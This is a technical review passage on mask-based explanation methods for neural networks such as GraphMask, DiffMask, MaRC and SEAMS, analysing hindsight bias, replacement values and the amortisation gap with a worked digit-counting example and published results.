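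The result for the top layer is easier to trust, because dropping its edges also disturbed the network but lowered performance by only 7 points. This small drop is hard to reconcile with the non-amortised masks, in which 91% of the retained edges are in the top layer. However, it does not prove that the network barely used the layer, because other parts of the network may have compensated for the missing edges.

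Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss coreference edges, which join different expressions for the same entity. In an earlier test, removing these edges had hardly hurt the network's performance, but GraphMask kept some of them. In the whole dataset, 32.4% of coreference edges joined mentions that a string-match edge also joined, compared with only 2.3% of the coreference edges that GraphMask kept. They conclude that the network relies on coreference in the harder cases that string matching misses, a role that an average loss of accuracy over all examples can easily hide.

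Integrated gradients also assigns little to the bottom layer, although it doesn't search for a small set of edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute this to its opening all the gates together. When every gate is at 0.5, information that has to cross an edge in all three layers keeps 0.5³ = 0.125 of its strength, while information that crosses only a top-layer edge keeps half. The method therefore undervalues information from far away. A low score for the bottom layer can have causes other than hindsight bias, so the shares alone are not enough to identify a method's fault.

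The WikiHop results firmly establish that amortisation changes the explanation. With the same network and type of gate, 51.6% of retained edges are in the bottom layer under one procedure and 0.4% under the other. The case for preferring the amortised explanation rests on the layer test and the coloured-edge task, where the answer is known.

Randomly removing retained edges also helps show whether amortised GraphMask kept too many. GraphMask removed 73% of the edges and lowered the score by 0.4 points, while randomly removing a quarter of the remaining edges lowered it by another 3.4. The pattern was the same in two networks for semantic role labelling, the task of identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. The larger network lost 0.5 points of F1 when GraphMask removed 96% of its messages, and another 3.5 when a random quarter of the rest were removed. The smaller one, which has no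 recurrent layers, lost 0.7 points and then 8.7. Many of the retained edges clearly matter, although random removal cannot show that each of them does. The results also do not favour amortisation, since randomly removing edges from a minimal per-instance mask would probably lower performance at least as quickly.

### Agreement between training runs

A mask predictor starts from random weights, so two training runs might produce different explanations of the same model. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask from five random seeds and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

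κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement is large when most edges are removed. If every run keeps 27% of the edges, two unrelated masks would agree on 0.27² + 0.73² ≈ 61% of all edges, and a kappa of 0.65 means agreement on about 86%. The last column of the table converts kappa into a more direct figure, assuming that all runs keep the same share of edges.

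| Network | Share of edges kept | Kappa | Chance that another run keeps a kept edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 27% | 0.65 | 74% |
| Semantic role labelling, with recurrent layers | 4% | 0.79 | 80% |
| Semantic role labelling, graph network only | 16% | 0.74 | 78% |

The masks are therefore stable enough for conclusions about types of edge or whole layers. They are less reliable for a single edge, because about one in four of the edges kept in one WikiHop run would be missing from another.

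For the BERT sentiment model, De Cao and colleagues found that DiffMask's hidden-state scores varied slightly less between seeds than its input scores, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.05. These scores range from 0 to 1, but many may be close to 0 in every run, which would make the average variation small even if the less clear-cut scores varied more.

Neither group gives corresponding figures for per-instance masks. The counting examples suggest that these masks would vary more, since keeping any one of three 8s works equally well, but nobody has yet measured the difference on a real task. Stability is also separate from faithfulness, since a predictor that always dropped the 1s would be perfectly consistent across seeds.

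### Later work and current language models

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no independent experiment that compares amortised and per-instance masks on a current language model. The search did not cover benchmarks for graph explainers or image methods, so comparisons may exist there. The main results above come from 2020, and the largest model tested was the 24-layer BERT. Later studies address parts of the question.

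Nalmpantis and colleagues tested Vision DiffMask on another counting task. They trained a vision transformer to count the red patches in a 3 × 3 grid, which it did without error. They expected a faithful explanation to mark either the red patches or all the others, since either group is enough to work out the count. In their example images, Vision DiffMask consistently marked one of these groups, while three methods based on attention or gradients sometimes failed to.

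The Vision DiffMask experiment is not an independent replication, because Wilker Aziz worked on both DiffMask and Vision DiffMask. It also doesn't test amortisation, because none of the rival methods fits a mask to a single image. Even if one did, the task would probably not expose hindsight bias. The model outputs the exact number of red patches, so a mask that preserves the output has to keep all of them if the replacement value counts as not red. In the coloured-edge task, the output shows only which colour is more common, so keeping one edge of that colour can be enough to preserve it.

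Nalmpantis and colleagues also ran removal tests on CIFAR-10 photographs. Vision DiffMask had the best result on two of the four measures, and an attention-based method had the best result on the other two.

More recently, an independent group tested trained selectors, which resemble mask predictors but choose features for a second network trained alongside or before them. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) generated data with 11 random features, only some of which determined the label. They compared their own selector with L2X, another trained selector, and with LIME and SHAP, which explain each input separately. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions around the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Each cell in the table gives two medians over 20 runs, first the percentage of relevant features found and then the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant.

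| What determines the label | Hide&Seek | L2X | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the product of two features | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 |
| the squares of four features | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 |
| one of these two rules, depending on the sign of an 11th feature | 99 / 4 | 44 / 65 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 |

Hide&Seek did best overall, but the table does not show that training across a dataset is better in general. L2X is also trained that way, and it found fewer relevant features than SHAP on all of these tasks. LIME was perfect on the squares task and failed on the product task, which suggests that its problem is interactions between features rather than hindsight bias.

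The third row also understates how well SHAP and LIME did. Ellinson and colleagues had both methods select five features for every input, although only three are relevant when the first rule applies, so at least 20% of the selected features would be irrelevant on average, however good the method. More importantly for this comparison, neither SHAP nor LIME searches for a smallest mask, and the correct answers describe how the data were generated, which may differ from how a trained network uses them.

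Research on current language models often masks their internal components and learns one mask for a whole task. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, assign a score Sᵢ to each component, such as an attention head or a neuron, and train these scores over many examples. At each step, they draw a random budget k and set the gates to

zᵢ = σ(Sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the gates add up to k

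The higher a component's score, the more open its gate is at every budget k. The method replaces whatever the gates remove with activations from a second input that has a different correct answer. Because k changes from step to step, one training run ranks the components for masks of all sizes.

This procedure gives every example of a task the same scores, so it is neither per-instance optimisation nor amortisation as defined here. The shared mask cannot overfit to one input, but it also cannot show that the model handled two inputs differently. On a benchmark with models of up to about 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B), the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The comparison shows that learning a shared mask is practical at this scale, but it includes no mask fitted to a single input.

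The benchmark might not detect hindsight bias either. It measures how strongly the masked model prefers the correct answer to the alternative, on a scale where the full model scores 1. A score of 5.6, averaged over masks of different sizes, means that the masked models tended to prefer the correct answer more strongly than the full model did. A mask can achieve this by removing components that work against the correct answer, even though the model used them. Arora and colleagues recognise that this scale has no upper limit and add a second measure, which checks only whether the masked model still prefers the correct answer. In the digits example, a single 8 would pass that check.

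## Replacement values and unnatural inputs

In the digits example, the replacement value was a blank that left the tally unchanged, and the model gave a sensible answer to every masked sequence. Hindsight bias alone still made the smallest mask omit most of the digits the model had counted. With real models, a mask fitted to one input can lose features in two more ways. If the optimiser also chooses the replacement value, it may find one that produces the prediction by itself. If the masked input looks nothing like the training data, a few leftover features can trigger the original prediction by accident.

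### Fitting the replacement value to one input

DiffMask learns the replacement vector b together with the gates. On a single input, this gives the optimiser a way to meet the objective without keeping anything. Suppose some vector b satisfies

f(b, b, …, b) = f(x)

Closing every gate then gives a count of 0 and a divergence of 0, and no other mask can score better.

The earlier sequence 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 has a tally of 1, so the probability of yes, σ(tally), is 0.73. If each b adds 1/7 to the tally, seven copies of b also give a tally of 1 and the same probability. The empty mask is then optimal, whereas with a neutral blank and a tolerance of 0.05, at least one 8 had to stay.

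In the last layer of the BERT sentiment model, setting b equal to the final state of the [CLS] token always reproduces the output exactly with every gate closed, because the classification step uses only that state. In lower layers, no b is guaranteed to reproduce the output, but b has 768 free numbers and only a few class probabilities have to match.

A b shared over a dataset cannot do this for every input. Once b has replaced all the states at one layer of BERT, the layers above receive the same vector at every position, whatever the sentence was. One constant input gives one output, but the model's predictions differ from sentence to sentence. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best constant output is the average of all the predictions, and the average divergence that remains is

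H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the reviews in a dataset get a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and the other half get 0.05, the result is 0.49, nearly ten times a tolerance of 0.05. If 90% of the reviews are positive, it falls to 0.21, and if all predictions were the same it would be 0. The protection therefore depends on varied predictions and a tight enough tolerance.

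De Cao and colleagues fitted both the gates and the replacement value b to a single sentence, using the version of DiffMask that masks BERT's hidden states. The resulting gates masked every hidden state at every layer, which they attribute to an ad hoc replacement value learned for that sentence. When they also removed the learned value, the masks showed no meaningful pattern. By contrast, amortised DiffMask gave its highest score in the last layer to the opening marker's state for 99% of the validation sentences, as expected.

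The two failures come from a figure for one example sentence, so they do not show how often this happens. The ablation also lacks a fourth case, amortisation without a learned value, which would show how much the learned value contributes once the predictor is shared. The argument about constant inputs is stronger than this evidence because it holds for any model whose predictions vary.

A per-instance run can prevent this failure without a mask predictor by using a b that is fixed in advance or learned on other inputs. A fixed b can still favour one class by chance. If the model gave a sentence made entirely of b a probability of 0.95 for "positive", the empty mask would explain every review with that prediction.

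### Input reduction

Changing the replacement value does not stop a model from responding oddly to fragments. In input reduction, Feng and colleagues delete words, so there is no replacement value, yet the remaining words often make no sense. They shortened only the question in question-answering tasks about passages (SQuAD) and images (VQA). In SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they shortened only the second sentence.

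| Task | Average words left | Words left after retraining | Model accuracy before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.4%, 78.0% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.7%, 85.7% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.6%, 61.5% |

In one SNLI example, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted that the two sentences contradicted each other, with a confidence of 0.98. It still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.71, when the second sentence was only the word "dancing", which does not contradict the first.

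Crowd workers also compared the reduced inputs with versions cut at random to the same length. They chose the reduced version 54% of the time for SQuAD, 62% for VQA and between 42% and 51% for the three SNLI classes, so the remaining words looked almost random to them.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for high confidence on real examples and never shows it an input on which it ought to be unsure. To test this, they retrained the models to keep their usual accuracy while giving uncertain outputs on reduced inputs:

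maximise Σ log f(y | x) + λ·Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples and the second over reduced ones, x̃. After retraining, accuracy barely changed, but reduction stopped earlier and left more than twice as many words on SQuAD. The original models' inputs had therefore shrunk to so few words partly because of accidents in how those models treated fragments. The retrained models still needed only two to five words, and the experiment does not show whether more such accidents or hindsight bias explain this.

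A short remnant can also reveal a real defect in the model. In the question about where the Broncos had practised, reduction first removed "Broncos", which the gradient had ranked as the least important word in the full question. A person could no longer tell which of the passage's two teams the question meant, yet the model's confidence in the start of its answer rose from 0.90 to 0.92. The model may have made little use of the word, in which case a mask that omits it is faithful.

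Accidental triggering and hindsight bias are separate faults. In the digits task, a researcher could use the digit 3 as the replacement value instead of a blank. The smallest mask would then turn 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 into 8 3 3 3 3 3 3. This masked input is natural, since it could occur in training, and the model is right to answer yes. But the mask still omits two 8s and both 1s. A remedy that only makes masked inputs more natural therefore cannot remove hindsight bias.

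### Outputs the model never learned

An input is out of distribution when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that, for a particular trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the drop in confidence on such an input. They therefore find it too weak to object, as researchers often do, that the drop could reflect either the missing information or the strangeness of the input.

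One argument against unnatural inputs is that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to treat features as evidence. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's output depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings, so the explanation partly reflects those instead.

They illustrate this with a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. If BERT's special mask token replaces the word, every masked input is the same, and that input never appears in training for this task. Suppose the model gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". If one random start gives the mask token 0.90, the divergence is about 0.02 and the empty mask passes a tolerance of 0.05. If another start gives it 0.30, the divergence is about 0.96 and the word has to stay, even though both models may have learned exactly the same thing about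 "superb".

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training to reduce the influence of such accidents. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label and a random mask that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six text classification datasets, this made the models much more robust to masked inputs and lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Bassan and colleagues object that random masking leaves open which features to hide and how many, and may hide critical ones.

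Feng and colleagues retrain the model to be uncertain when little of the input remains, whereas Hase and colleagues retrain it to predict the label anyway. Both methods address accidental triggering by training the model's response to fragments. But a model that can predict well from 5% of a text may need fewer words to reproduce its output, so Hase and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Training, could make hindsight bias worse. Both methods also change the model, so neither helps someone who has to explain a model already in use.

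Hase and colleagues also compared ways of searching for the best small sets of words, giving each method the same amount of computation. Only their Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search. It outperformed the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. But a better search does not reduce hindsight bias.

### Smooth masks and MaRC

The oldest defence in per-instance optimisation is to restrict the shape of the mask. Fong and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty and coarse grid, for example, prevent the mask from selecting isolated pixels, which makes accidental triggers harder for the optimiser to find.

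Smoothness constraints have little effect on hindsight bias. Suppose a mask on 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 must keep a run of three neighbouring digits. Of the five possible runs, only 8 8 3 gives the answer yes. It includes two of the three 8s and neither 1, and the 3 is there only because of its position. Smoothness constraints add neighbours of the kept features, whether or not the model used them.

MaRC, which Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) introduced in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, combines a softer form of smoothness with other safeguards. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a width ρᵢ, and the gate of word j depends on all the weights nearby:

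zⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ·exp(−d(i, j)² / ρᵢ))

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two words. With a width of 4, a weight passes 78% of its strength to the next word and 11% to a word three places away. With a width of 1, the figures are 37% and 0.01%. A penalty favours large widths but still allows a sharp boundary where one improves the rest of the objective. Brinner and Zarrieß want neighbouring words in the explanation because "good" has a different effect after "not", and a reader who sees only "good" can't tell whether "not" came before it.

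The full objective joins the preservation and deletion games:

minimise −log f_c(x̂) + log f_c(x̃) + size penalty + width penalty

As before, x̂ is the input under the mask and x̃ is the input under the inverted mask. For text, the replacement value is the padding token that fills up short inputs, which the model has learned to treat as uninformative. This token is fixed, so the optimiser cannot fit the replacement to an individual text. Each step also adds random noise to the masked inputs and randomly sets some gates to 0 or 1.

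Brinner and Zarrieß used a BERT classifier of film reviews to test each part by leaving it out. The first measure in the table is overlap with whole passages that annotators marked, so it concerns plausibility.

| Version | Overlap with annotated passages (F1) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| without noise | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.487 |
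| without the width penalty | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| without the inverted mask | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| without the size penalty | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |

Removing the width penalty nearly halved the overlap with annotators but slightly raised comprehensiveness. Smoothness therefore made the explanations look more human without helping them capture more of the evidence. Removing the inverted mask instead lowered comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304. This drop is partly expected, since comprehensiveness measures much the same thing as the removed term. Sampled Shapley values, which involve no search for a small set, beat MaRC on both comprehensiveness (0.728) and sufficiency (−0.015).

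In the digit example, with σ(tally) as the probability of yes, the first two terms of the objective add up to −0.38 if the mask keeps one 8 and −2.08 if it keeps all three. Each additional 8 strengthens the kept part and weakens the rest, so the mask keeps all three unless the size penalty is large. Adding a 1 to the three 8s raises the sum to −1.19, so the optimiser leaves out both 1s. The inverted mask thus lets MaRC recover redundant evidence for the prediction, which is part of what hindsight bias removes, but MaRC still discards the evidence against it.

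Its effect on accidental triggering is harder to judge. Padding normally comes at the end of a text, so a review with padding in the middle is still unusual. Noise made only a modest difference in the ablation. None of these measures directly tests whether the kept words trigger the prediction for the same reason as in the full review.

### SEAMS: distractors and augmentations

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, use a different defence for images. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small mask that works under many random changes to the masked image. The optimiser adjusts the gates z and a budget α, which limits the average gate value. At each of 2,000 steps, SEAMS does the following:

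1. Make four distractors by rotating, warping, recolouring and partly covering the original image.
2. Build a masked image from each one, filling the removed regions with a mixture of the distractor and a heavily blurred copy of the original.
3. Crop, rotate, blur and recolour the masked images at random, and run the model on them.
4. Change the gates and α to reduce the squared difference from the original output plus 2α.

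Where a gate is 0, the fill is α parts distractor and 1 − α parts blurred original. The budget α starts at 0.25. When the method preserved a class probability of a small vision transformer on ten test images, α averaged 0.017 by the end of the run. On average, a blurred copy of the image being explained then made up over 98% of the fill, so the fill could still help to produce the prediction.

Trędowicz and colleagues found that masked images kept an average class probability of 0.934 with the blurred fill, but only 0.682 with plain grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability fell from 1.00 to 0.26. They regard this drop as a measure of how much the mask relies on the blurred context, not as a defect. However, it means that the mask alone is often not a sufficient subset, since some of the information comes from outside it.

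A test on a second network gives better evidence that the kept pixels are not accidental triggers. The researchers kept the 10% of pixels that ranked highest for the small transformer, filled in the rest by interpolation, and gave the images to a convolutional network that was not used in the optimisation. This network gave the correct class an average probability of 53.6%, compared with 58.8% for the transformer. A quirk of one network would be less likely to work on another. However, randomly scattered pixels reached 43.9% on the second network, so the margin over chance is limited. Interpolation can rebuild much of an image from evenly scattered points.

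The SEAMS masks still show hindsight bias. In photographs with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, the mask covered only one or a few of them. Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen such images and call the result "a direct consequence of the sufficiency formulation". One strawberry is enough for the label, just as one 8 is enough for the answer yes, and random crops, distractors and a longer search do not change that. Going from 50 to 500 steps made the masks sparser, and the class probability on the best 10% of pixels fell from 79.6% to 73.1%.

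Trędowicz and colleagues do not compare versions of SEAMS with and without the distractors and the augmentations, so the separate contribution of each is unknown.

### Masks that survive the worst replacement

A stricter approach requires that no choice of values for the removed features can change the prediction. An optimiser can enforce this with an adversary that repeatedly changes the features outside the mask in the direction that most weakens the prediction, while the optimiser reopens gates until the attack fails. This rules out solutions that rely on a vector b that happens to produce the right output, or on kept features that preserve the prediction with only one kind of replacement value.

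In practice, the adversary can usually change pixels only within a limited range. Bassan and colleagues let it change each pixel outside the mask by at most 0.12, so most of the original image remained visible. They compared several existing methods on standard classifiers. For handwritten digits, the method of Carter and colleagues kept 2.35% of the pixels, and 98.1% of these sets preserved the prediction under this attack. When the researchers set all the other pixels to zero, only 46.1% of the same sets did. On ImageNet photographs, sets with 0.15% of the pixels survived the attack in 77.3% of cases. Passing a limited attack is therefore weak evidence that the kept pixels are enough by themselves.

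Sets found with one kind of replacement can also fail with another. On film reviews, the rules of Ribeiro and colleagues preserved the prediction in 89.1% of cases when random words replaced the other words, but in only 39.6% when the mask token replaced them. Testing several replacements would expose such cases. MaRC does something similar for images by averaging its objective over a set of uninformative backgrounds.

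When replacement values have an unlimited range, the worst-case requirement rules out accidental triggering, but it makes the mask larger for reasons unrelated to what the model used. The adversary may try inputs that would never occur, and the mask must keep features just to block them. In the digits example, such a mask kept the 3 and the 5 but neither of the 1s, so the requirement does not remove hindsight bias either.

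The computation is also harder. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction under every replacement within a range belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. Approximating the set's size to within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of features is just as hard.

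## Which part of amortisation prevents erasure

On the coloured-edge task, GraphMask's shared predictor recovered every edge that the network had counted, while the version fitted to one graph at a time recovered about a quarter. Training on many graphs cannot fully explain this difference, because a predictor trained on any number of inputs can still reproduce erasure search if it reads the whole input and can represent any function of it.

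### An unrestricted predictor

Hold the replacement value b and the weight λ fixed, and let J(γ; x) again be the objective for input x with gate parameters γ. If the mask predictor g may be any function of the full input, then

min over g of [average of J(g(x); x)] = average of [min over γ of J(γ; x)]

The left side is amortised training and the right side is per-instance optimisation. Two steps prove that they are equal:

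1. For every input, g(x) is one possible choice of γ, so J(g(x); x) is at least as high as the minimum for that input. The left side therefore cannot be lower than the right.
2. Find the best γ for every input separately and let g*(x) be the result for x. Since g may be any function, g* is a valid predictor, and its average objective equals the right side. The left side therefore cannot be higher.

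*Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes amortisation as "pulling the max out of the expectation", which means optimising the average once instead of optimising each case separately. The proof shows that this makes no difference unless g is restricted.

The predictor g* can be a short rule that works on new inputs, rather than a lookup table that fails on them. In the task of deciding whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s, the rule keeps only the first 8 if the 8s outnumber the 1s, and keeps nothing otherwise. This gives the erasure mask for every possible sequence. Hindsight bias can therefore generalise perfectly, and testing a predictor on held-out inputs would not reveal it.

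Sharing λ does not help prevent erasure either, because a limit on the average divergence is weaker than the same limit on every input. The smallest masks that meet the average limit are therefore the same size or smaller on average.

### The amortisation gap

Any protection must therefore come from limits on what g reads or can express. Such limits usually prevent g from reaching the minimum for every input, and the shortfall is the amortisation gap:

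gap = average of J(g(x); x) − average of [min over γ of J(γ; x)]

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) introduced the term "amortisation gap" in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, a study of networks that learn to generate data from hidden variables. In these networks, an encoder predicts which values of the hidden variables could have produced each data point, instead of fitting the values separately for each point. Cremer and colleagues measured the gap by also running the separate fits on up to 1,000 images per dataset. On small pictures of clothing, the gap was 4.22 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and a larger encoder reduced it to 3.09.

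The gap is an error for such an encoder. But for a mask predictor, a gap of zero means that every mask is as small as the one from erasure search, so some gap is necessary to keep any features that the model used and erasure search omits. In the digits example, suppose a predictor keeps all the 8s and 1s in 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 and in 8 1 3 1. It keeps five digits and three digits, an average of 4, while erasure search keeps one and none, an average of 0.5. If J counts the kept digits as long as the answer is right, the gap is 3.5, and all of it comes from digits that the model counted.

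### Features that look alike to the predictor

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, give two conditions for one shared function to match separate fits in statistical inference. Some function of the network's input must produce the best answer in every case, and the network must be able to represent that function. The first condition fails when two cases have identical inputs but need different answers. In one of their time-series models, it fails if the network reads only the current observation, but holds if the network also reads the previous one.

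A mask predictor that reads the full input always meets the first condition, because the frozen model treats identical inputs identically. A predictor that reads less may not meet it. For example, a predictor that sets each digit's gate from that digit and the query alone must treat all 8s alike and all 1s alike, so it cannot keep one 8 and drop the others. It has four possible rules for the 8s and 1s, and the other digits do not affect the answer. The table shows the tally and the answer that each rule gives on one input of each kind.

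| Rule | 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 (correct answer: yes) | 8 1 3 1 (correct answer: no) |
|---|---|---|
| keep 8s and 1s | 1, yes | −1, no |
| keep only 8s | 3, yes | 1, yes (wrong) |
| keep only 1s | −2, no (wrong) | −2, no |
| keep neither | 0, no (wrong) | 0, no |

Only the rule that keeps both digits gives the correct answer on both inputs. The first input rules out dropping the 8s, and the second rules out dropping the 1s. The second input has to contain an 8 because on 1 3 1, keeping only the 8s would leave a tally of 0, and the answer would still be no.

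The check also shows why the predictor needs a varied dataset. If a wrong answer has a divergence of 2 and the tolerance is 0.05, the rule that keeps only 8s passes whenever at most 2.5% of the inputs are "no" inputs that contain an 8. The predictor would then drop every 1, even where this changes the answer.

The result changes when the predictor has more information about each digit. The next table gives the smallest rule that answers every sequence correctly, assuming the query can name any two digits and a sequence can end at any position. The last column shows the gap over the two example sequences.

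| What the predictor reads besides the digit | Smallest rule for the query "more 8s than 1s" | Kept in 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 | Kept in 8 1 3 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | keep every digit | all seven digits | all four digits | 5 |
| the query | keep every 8 and every 1 | three 8s, two 1s | the 8, both 1s | 3.5 |
| the query and the final answer | if yes, keep every 8; if no, keep nothing | three 8s | nothing | 1 |
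| the query and all earlier digits | keep a digit only if it changes the running answer | the first 8 | the 8 and the first 1 | 1 |
| the query and the whole sequence | if yes, keep one 8; if no, keep nothing | one 8 | nothing | 0 |

Only the predictor that receives the digit and the query recovers exactly the digits that the model counted. Predictors that receive less information also keep the 3 and the 5, so a larger gap is not always better. Those that receive more start to drop digits that the model counted.

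*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect as a fault. It studies sequence models whose encoders read past observations but not future ones. Such an encoder must return the same answer for all cases that give it the same input, however large its capacity. If two of these cases need very different answers, the best shared answer can lie between them and suit neither. With masks, the shared answer usually keeps too many features, because the tolerance forbids dropping a feature that too many of the cases need.

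Bayer and colleagues also find that the problem disappears when the missing information would not change the answer. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) gives a recent example, using networks that infer a function from n observed points. One part of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the encoder receives a simple average of the points, and roughly in proportion to 1/n² when it receives a summary that determines the quantity it has to predict. A mask predictor receives such a summary if its hidden states reveal which features erasure search would keep, and this removes the protection.

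### Limits on what the predictor can express

A predictor that takes everything as input can also be too simple to represent the erasure rule. This protection is less secure, because a larger network may be able to represent it. Having far fewer parameters than there are gates in the dataset also does little to prevent erasure. Margossian and Blei found that a shared function could match the separate fits without needing more parameters as the dataset grew.

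Work on generative models suggests that restricting an encoder can be useful. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) added noise to the encoder's input, which forces similar inputs to have similar outputs. This lowered the model's loss on held-out images of handwritten digits from 86.93 to 86.46 nats, while a larger encoder raised it to 87.43. The parallel with masks is loose because the generator is trained with the encoder and can overfit, whereas the model that a mask explains stays frozen.

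Smoothness can also make a mask too large. Suppose a predictor cannot distinguish 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 from any copy with one digit changed, so it has to keep the same positions in all of them. If an 8 becomes a 3, or the 3 or the 5 becomes a 1, the tally falls to 0 and the answer changes to no, so the mask has to include the 8s, the 3 and the 5. It also has to include both 1s, because without them the remaining 8s would still give yes after one 8 had changed. The predictor would therefore keep all seven digits.

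De Cao and colleagues report, without figures, that changing the architecture of DiffMask's classifiers had little effect on the final results. This suggests that the classifiers' inputs matter more than their architecture. Dabkowski and Gal's image predictor reads the whole picture and the class to explain, so its information is not restricted. If it keeps every strawberry in a basket instead of one, the cause must be its architecture, its training or the other terms in its objective.

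### Look-ahead

Unlike GraphMask, the original Readout Bottleneck has look-ahead, meaning access to information that the model computes only after the point being studied. Schlichtkrull et al. and De Cao et al. both argue that this makes it vulnerable to hindsight bias.

In the digits example, a predictor needs very little later information to erase evidence. If it reads only one digit and the query, it keeps everything the model counted. If it also reads the final yes-or-no answer, it can drop all the 1s when the answer is yes and everything when the answer is no. It still cannot tell one 8 from another, so it keeps all three in the first sequence, but it has dropped all the evidence against the prediction.

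DiffMask's input masks are a less clear case. When a researcher studies layer ℓ, the classifiers take no input from above that layer, so DiffMask has no look-ahead relative to ℓ. But its gates act on the input words, and the higher ℓ is, the more of the model's later computation is available to the classifiers for selecting which words to remove. Near the top of the network, the hidden states contain a nearly finished prediction. GraphMask and the DiffMask variant that masks hidden states avoid this problem because each gate acts at the same depth as the information that sets it.

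De Cao and colleagues' question-answering results are consistent with a drift towards erasure. In the higher layers, DiffMask kept little except the question and the answer, which they interpret as the model narrowing down what it needs. But BERT computes the answer's position from its final states, so a classifier at the last layer could learn to keep only the words in the predicted answer. If the model usually predicts the same answer when given only that answer, as it did in the Broncos example, this rule would preserve most predictions and reproduce erasure.

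The drift is incomplete, because DiffMask kept the question, which erasure search removed. Training may not have found the rule, or removing the question may change the output more often than one example suggests. Comparing DiffMask's masks with per-instance masks at each depth would show how far the drift goes, but De Cao and colleagues do not report this comparison. PGExplainer and Vision DiffMask use the final layer's states for every mask, so all their masks carry the same risk.

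Avoiding look-ahead does not guarantee protection against erasure either. In the digit-counting network, the feed-forward layer's output for one 8 contains no information about the other digits, but the recurrent layer's state after each digit must reflect the count so far. A classifier that read the digit together with this state could learn to keep only the digits that change the running answer. On 8 8 3 1 8 1 5, it would keep only the first 8, as erasure search does, without using information from later layers or later digits.

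This also makes the WikiHop results harder to interpret. At the bottom layer of that network, a node's state contains only the query and the node's own mention, while at the top layer it also contains information from up to two steps away. GraphMask's predictor may therefore keep more edges at the bottom partly because it lacks the information to identify the dispensable ones, as in the first row of the digits table. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that 11.8% of the retained edges at the bottom layer were on paths from mentions of the query entity, compared with 73.8% at the top. The network may use these paths more in higher layers, but the predictor also has more information there for discarding other edges. Part of the increase also occurs because longer paths reach more edges.

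### What the ablations leave open

GraphMask guards against hindsight bias by training on many examples and by preventing look-ahead, and its non-amortised version removes both safeguards. Schlichtkrull and colleagues considered it wasteful to train a neural network on one example, so they gave each gate its own free parameter, which can take any value regardless of what information the model being explained had at that point. The comparison therefore shows that the two safeguards work in combination, but not what each contributes.

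The digits example suggests the results of the missing experiments. Each cell gives the smallest mask for 8 8 3 1 8 1 5, then the one for 8 1 3 1.

| | Fitted to one sequence | Trained on many sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Each gate can depend on the whole sequence | one 8; nothing | one 8; nothing |
| Each gate depends only on its digit and the query | three 8s; nothing | three 8s and two 1s; the 8 and both 1s |

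The published comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells. Neither safeguard is enough alone. Training on many sequences does not help if the gates can depend on the whole sequence. Limiting the information but fitting the predictor to one sequence does slightly better on the "yes" input, because the predictor must keep all the 8s or none. However, it can still drop the 1s, since no other sequence prevents this. DiffMask's ablation on hidden states is harder still to interpret, because it also lets the replacement value adapt to a single sentence.

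Even together, the two safeguards are not sufficient. For the coloured-edge task, Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted the Readout Bottleneck to graphs and removed its look-ahead. The adapted predictor took the same node states and message as input as GraphMask and was trained on the same kind of data, but its F1 was only 52.6.

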